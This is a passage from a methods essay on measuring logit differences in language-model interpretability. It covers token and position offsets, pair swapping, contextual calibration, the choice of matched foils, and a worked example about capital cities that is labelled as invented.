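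Part of the offset can be computed from GPT-2's weights. The model's final normalisation adds a fixed vector to every activation, and that vector's dot product with a token's output vector is a constant term in the token's logit. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found that this constant follows word frequency in GPT-2 small, with a rank correlation of 0.78. When they removed the vector, the model's average predictions moved far from the word frequencies in its training data, with the divergence rising from 0.14 to 0.83. In GPT-2 XL the divergence rose only to 0.17, so other parts of the larger network must make most of the adjustment for word frequency, and subtracting the constant is not enough to remove the offset.

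TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* swaps the right answer in four pairs of store sentences. From its logit differences for GPT-2 small, we can calculate the signal and the offset:

| Names, in order of mention | First name right | Second name right | Signal | Offset towards second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary | 3.20 | 3.34 | 3.27 | 0.07 |
| Tom, James | 2.71 | 3.80 | 3.25 | 0.54 |
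| Dan, Sid | 1.72 | 5.28 | 3.50 | 1.78 |
| Martin, Amy | 2.60 | 5.77 | 4.18 | 1.58 |

The single differences range from 1.72 to 5.77, while the signals range only from 3.25 to 4.18. The first row also shows why the whole offset has to be measured. The fixed vector favours " John" by about 1 logit, but the total offset slightly favours " Mary", so something else in the model must slightly outweigh the fixed vector.

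The offset may come from word order, since it favours the second name in all four pairs. The demo never reverses the order of the names, so its offsets may combine a bias toward a token with a bias toward a position. Running each pair in both orders would separate the two, because a token bias stays with the same name when the order changes, while a position bias moves to the other name.

### When the offset does not cancel

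The derivation assumes that both prompts have the same signal and the same offset. If they may differ, then

$$\frac{D_a + D_b}{2} = \frac{s_a + s_b}{2} + \frac{o_a - o_b}{2}, \qquad \frac{D_a - D_b}{2} = \frac{o_a + o_b}{2} + \frac{s_a - s_b}{2}.$$

If the signals are unequal, the first formula still gives their average, but the estimate of the offset becomes unreliable. The values 4.0 and 1.0 could also come from a model with no offset and a much stronger signal for one capital than for the other.

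An offset that depends on the context is a bigger problem, because half the difference between the two offsets ends up in the estimated signal. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, give an example from model evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference, and the verdict was whichever of "Yes" and "No" had the higher logit. The prompt contained four worked examples. On the same 200 answers, of which people accepted 56.5%, the judge's acceptance rate depended on the verdicts in those examples:

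| Verdicts in the examples | Answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| One Yes, three No | 58.0 |
| Two Yes, two No (two sets) | 55.5 and 55.0 |
| Three Yes, one No | 86.0 |

The shift went in only one direction, and a second dataset showed the same pattern. However, each unequal mix had only one set of examples, and the set with three Yes verdicts also had a different mix of question types, so the asymmetry is less certain than the dependence on the examples. When swapping pairs, researchers should keep the worked examples identical in both directions, because changing the examples' labels along with the right answer may also change the offset.

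### The normalised patching score

Patching results are usually reported on a scale from the corrupted run to the clean run. Zhang and Nanda always divide the logit difference in this way:

$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Every $D$ is the logit of $a$ minus the logit of $b$, even in the corrupted run, where $b$ is the correct answer. With the signal and offset from above, the clean run gives $2.5 + 1.5 = 4.0$ and the corrupted run gives $-2.5 + 1.5 = -1.0$. If a patch brings the difference to 1.5, the score is $(1.5 + 1.0)/5.0 = 0.5$. Without the offset, the three values would be 2.5, −2.5 and 0, and the score would still be 0.5.

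A constant offset is present in all three runs, so both subtractions remove it. Simpler measures leave it in. The patched run's logit difference of 1.5 is entirely offset, with no signal, but it is 37.5% of the clean logit difference, which suggests that the model still prefers $a$.

The score is still biased if the patch changes the offset. A change of 0.5 in favour of $a$ would raise the score from 0.5 to 0.6. If the two prompts swapped roles, the same change would lower it to 0.4. Averaging the scores from both directions therefore removes the error if the patch changes the offset by the same amount in each.

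Even after averaging, a patch that breaks the model and leaves both logits equal scores 0.5, so researchers still need to check each answer's logit separately, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise.

### A prompt without the relevant information

Researchers can measure the offset more directly by removing the part of the prompt that determines the answer. For example, "The capital of France is" could become "The capital of N/A is". Any remaining preference for " Paris" over " Rome" can't come from the country's name, so the researcher subtracts it from the logit difference on the original prompt. Subtracting the neutral-prompt score makes a similar correction for whole answers.

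Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced the placeholder method in *Calibrate Before Use* and called it contextual calibration. For classifying reviews as positive or negative, they kept the worked examples and replaced the review with "N/A". The two labels should then have been equally likely, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% of their combined probability, an offset of $\log(0.618/0.382) \approx 0.48$. To correct for this, they divided each label's probability by its probability after the placeholder. With two labels, this is the same as subtracting the placeholder's logit difference from the review's. They averaged the placeholder probabilities over "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string, and for factual questions they replaced only the subject, as in "N/A was born in". Calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

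Later work found that a placeholder is not always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both, the model leans towards saying they match, probably because the two strings are identical. Subtracting this baseline would add a bias instead of removing one.

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, compared corrections on several kinds of question. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, contextual calibration raised accuracy by 6.6 to 11.8 points on six sets of yes/no and entailment questions but lowered it by 9.5 to 14.0 points on the four subject groups of MMLU. Their own method averages each option's log-probability over about 100 questions, with every option correct equally often, and subtracts that average, so it needs no placeholder. With two options and one question for each correct answer,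 this is pair swapping. Their method changed accuracy on MMLU by less than a point and raised it on the other six sets by 5.4 to 28.9 points.

When they reused a correction from another model or another prompt format, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. A correction from another dataset did so in 22% of cases. A researcher therefore has to measure the offset on the exact model and prompt format of the experiment.

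Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, provide evidence on whether a constant offset is a good description. Of 45 cases in which a model gave nearly the same label to every input, contextual calibration repaired 16. A score relative to a neutral prompt, like that of Holtzman and colleagues, repaired 4. Subtracting the average log-odds over all the test inputs restored a balanced mix of labels in all 45 and good accuracy in 36.

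The 45 out of 45 is weaker evidence than it seems, because about half the values in most sets of numbers lie above the average. The recovered accuracy is better evidence, because the model did distinguish the inputs in those 36 cases and a single constant had hidden it. The placeholder often failed to reveal the size of that constant, so swapping the right answers is the safer control where it is possible. The prompt without the information is most useful as a third measurement, when the two directions disagree and the researcher wants to know why.

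In a patching experiment, the placeholder should have as many tokens as the country name it replaces, so that later words keep their positions. The total probability of the answer options should also be measured again, since a model may not name a city after "N/A".

### Choosing a matched foil

A good foil is a token-matched baseline for the right answer, which means that it has the same token count, the same form and about the same frequency. A researcher can select foils as follows:

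1. List wrong answers of the same kind, such as other capitals. If the foil isn't a city, the logit difference partly measures whether the model expects a city.
2. Encode each candidate in the prompt, and keep those with the same number of tokens, the same leading space and the same capitalisation as the right answer.
3. Count how often each remaining token ID occurs in a large sample of text, and keep those within, say, a factor of two of the right answer. The count should be for the token, because the word's total also includes its other forms.
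4. Remove any candidate that appears in the prompt, since the model could copy it.
5. Use several foils for each answer, and report how much the result varies between them.

None of these steps guarantees equal offsets. In 14 cases in Guo and Yuan's data, one label word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other, but the model favoured the more frequent word in only 7 of them, no better than chance. Three other pairs had equal token counts under all five models' tokenizers, and models still collapsed onto one label. The model's preference before it saw any worked examples was a better guide, matching the direction of collapse in 33 of 45 cases. Matching is therefore a first check, and the researcher should still swap the answers or measure the offset directly.

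If the answers differ in token count, the correction has to cover the whole answer. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that standard calibration does not account for a bias between labels with different numbers of tokens, and proposes calibrating on the full label.

A control rules out only the explanation it was matched for. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that for most tasks, removing the task's circuit did more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size and type. But removing a different task's circuit did almost as much damage, with an average gap of only 0.7 percentage points under one of their two search methods. The random control ruled out loss of capacity as the explanation, but only the second control showed that the circuits were not specific to their tasks. An equivalent second control for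 tokens is to score the same two answers after an unrelated prompt, such as "My favourite city is". If the difference is as large there, the original difference is not evidence of knowledge about capitals.

### A baseline from the tokenizer alone

With dozens of answers, a researcher can ask how much of the measured effect is predictable without running the model at all. For each item $k$, let $y_k$ be the measured effect, $n_k$ the answer's token count minus the foil's, $c_k$ a variable that is 1 if their spacing or capitals differ and 0 otherwise, and $f_k$ the ratio of their frequencies. The baseline is an ordinary regression:

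$$y_k = \beta_0 + \beta_1 n_k + \beta_2 c_k + \beta_3 \log f_k + \text{error}.$$

The researcher fits a statistical model with three token-based predictors on some of the items, predicts the rest, and repeats this with the variable under study added, such as a country's region. If the added variable hardly improves the predictions, the data can't separate its effect from a token effect. Testing on items left out of the fit matters because three predictors can fit a small sample well by chance.

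Zhao and colleagues report that when GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The frequency of a topic's name had a correlation of 0.67 with how often the model chose it, so name frequency alone accounts for about 45% of the variation between topics.

A baseline can succeed even when the effect is real. Famous cities have frequent names, and a model may also have learned more about them, so the regression can absorb that learning along with the offset. Swapping helps because it removes the offset but keeps what the model has learned. Whatever the regression shows, researchers should also report results by token count, so that readers can see whether the effect exists among whole-token answers.

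### An invented example with capital cities

*The model, the experiment and all the numbers in this example are invented.* A researcher wants to know whether a model recalls European capitals more strongly than African ones. The prompts have the form "The capital of France is", with 40 countries per region. The score is the logit of the capital's first token minus the logit of " Tokyo". The average is 5.0 for Europe and 2.6 for Africa, which looks like a large difference in knowledge. The researcher then adds one control at a time:

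| Measurement | Countries (Europe, Africa) | Europe | Africa | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token against " Tokyo" | 40, 40 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Only capitals that are one token | 24, 8 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Also matched on frequency | 8, 8 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Same capitals, swapped in pairs | 8, 8 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the researcher pairs capitals from the same region, scoring " Paris" against " Rome" for France and " Rome" against " Paris" for Italy. If the researcher swapped each capital with " Tokyo" instead, half of every score would measure how well the model knows Japan's capital, and any real gap between the regions would shrink by half.

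As a check, the researcher returns to " Tokyo" as the foil and replaces the country with "N/A". The gap between the regions across the 16 capitals is still 0.7, close to the 0.6 that swapping removed. This suggests that most of the 0.6 was an offset.

The remaining gap of 0.2 has a 95% interval of −0.6 to 1.0, so it could be zero or larger than the gap in the third row. The result is limited to capitals whose names are single tokens and fairly frequent. The first control removed 32 of the 40 African capitals and 16 of the 40 European ones, and the model may really know those 32 less well. The researcher can say that the original gap was mostly due to the choice of tokens and countries, but not that the model knows both regions equally well. Testing the excluded capitals would require scores for whole answers.

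### What to publish

Another researcher can repeat or correct an experiment of this kind only if the report includes:

- **Token IDs:** the IDs of all answers and foils, with the strings beside them and the spaces visible.
- **Prompt endings:** the exact last characters of each prompt after any chat template, and the last few token IDs.
- **Exclusions:** the rule for leaving items out, and the number left out in each group.
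- **Start token:** whether the input had one, and whether the library or the researcher added it.
- **Scoring rule:** which tokens count towards each answer, how their scores are combined, and the results for each direction of a swapped pair.
- **Tokenizer version:** the name and version of the tokenizer and of the library that loaded it.
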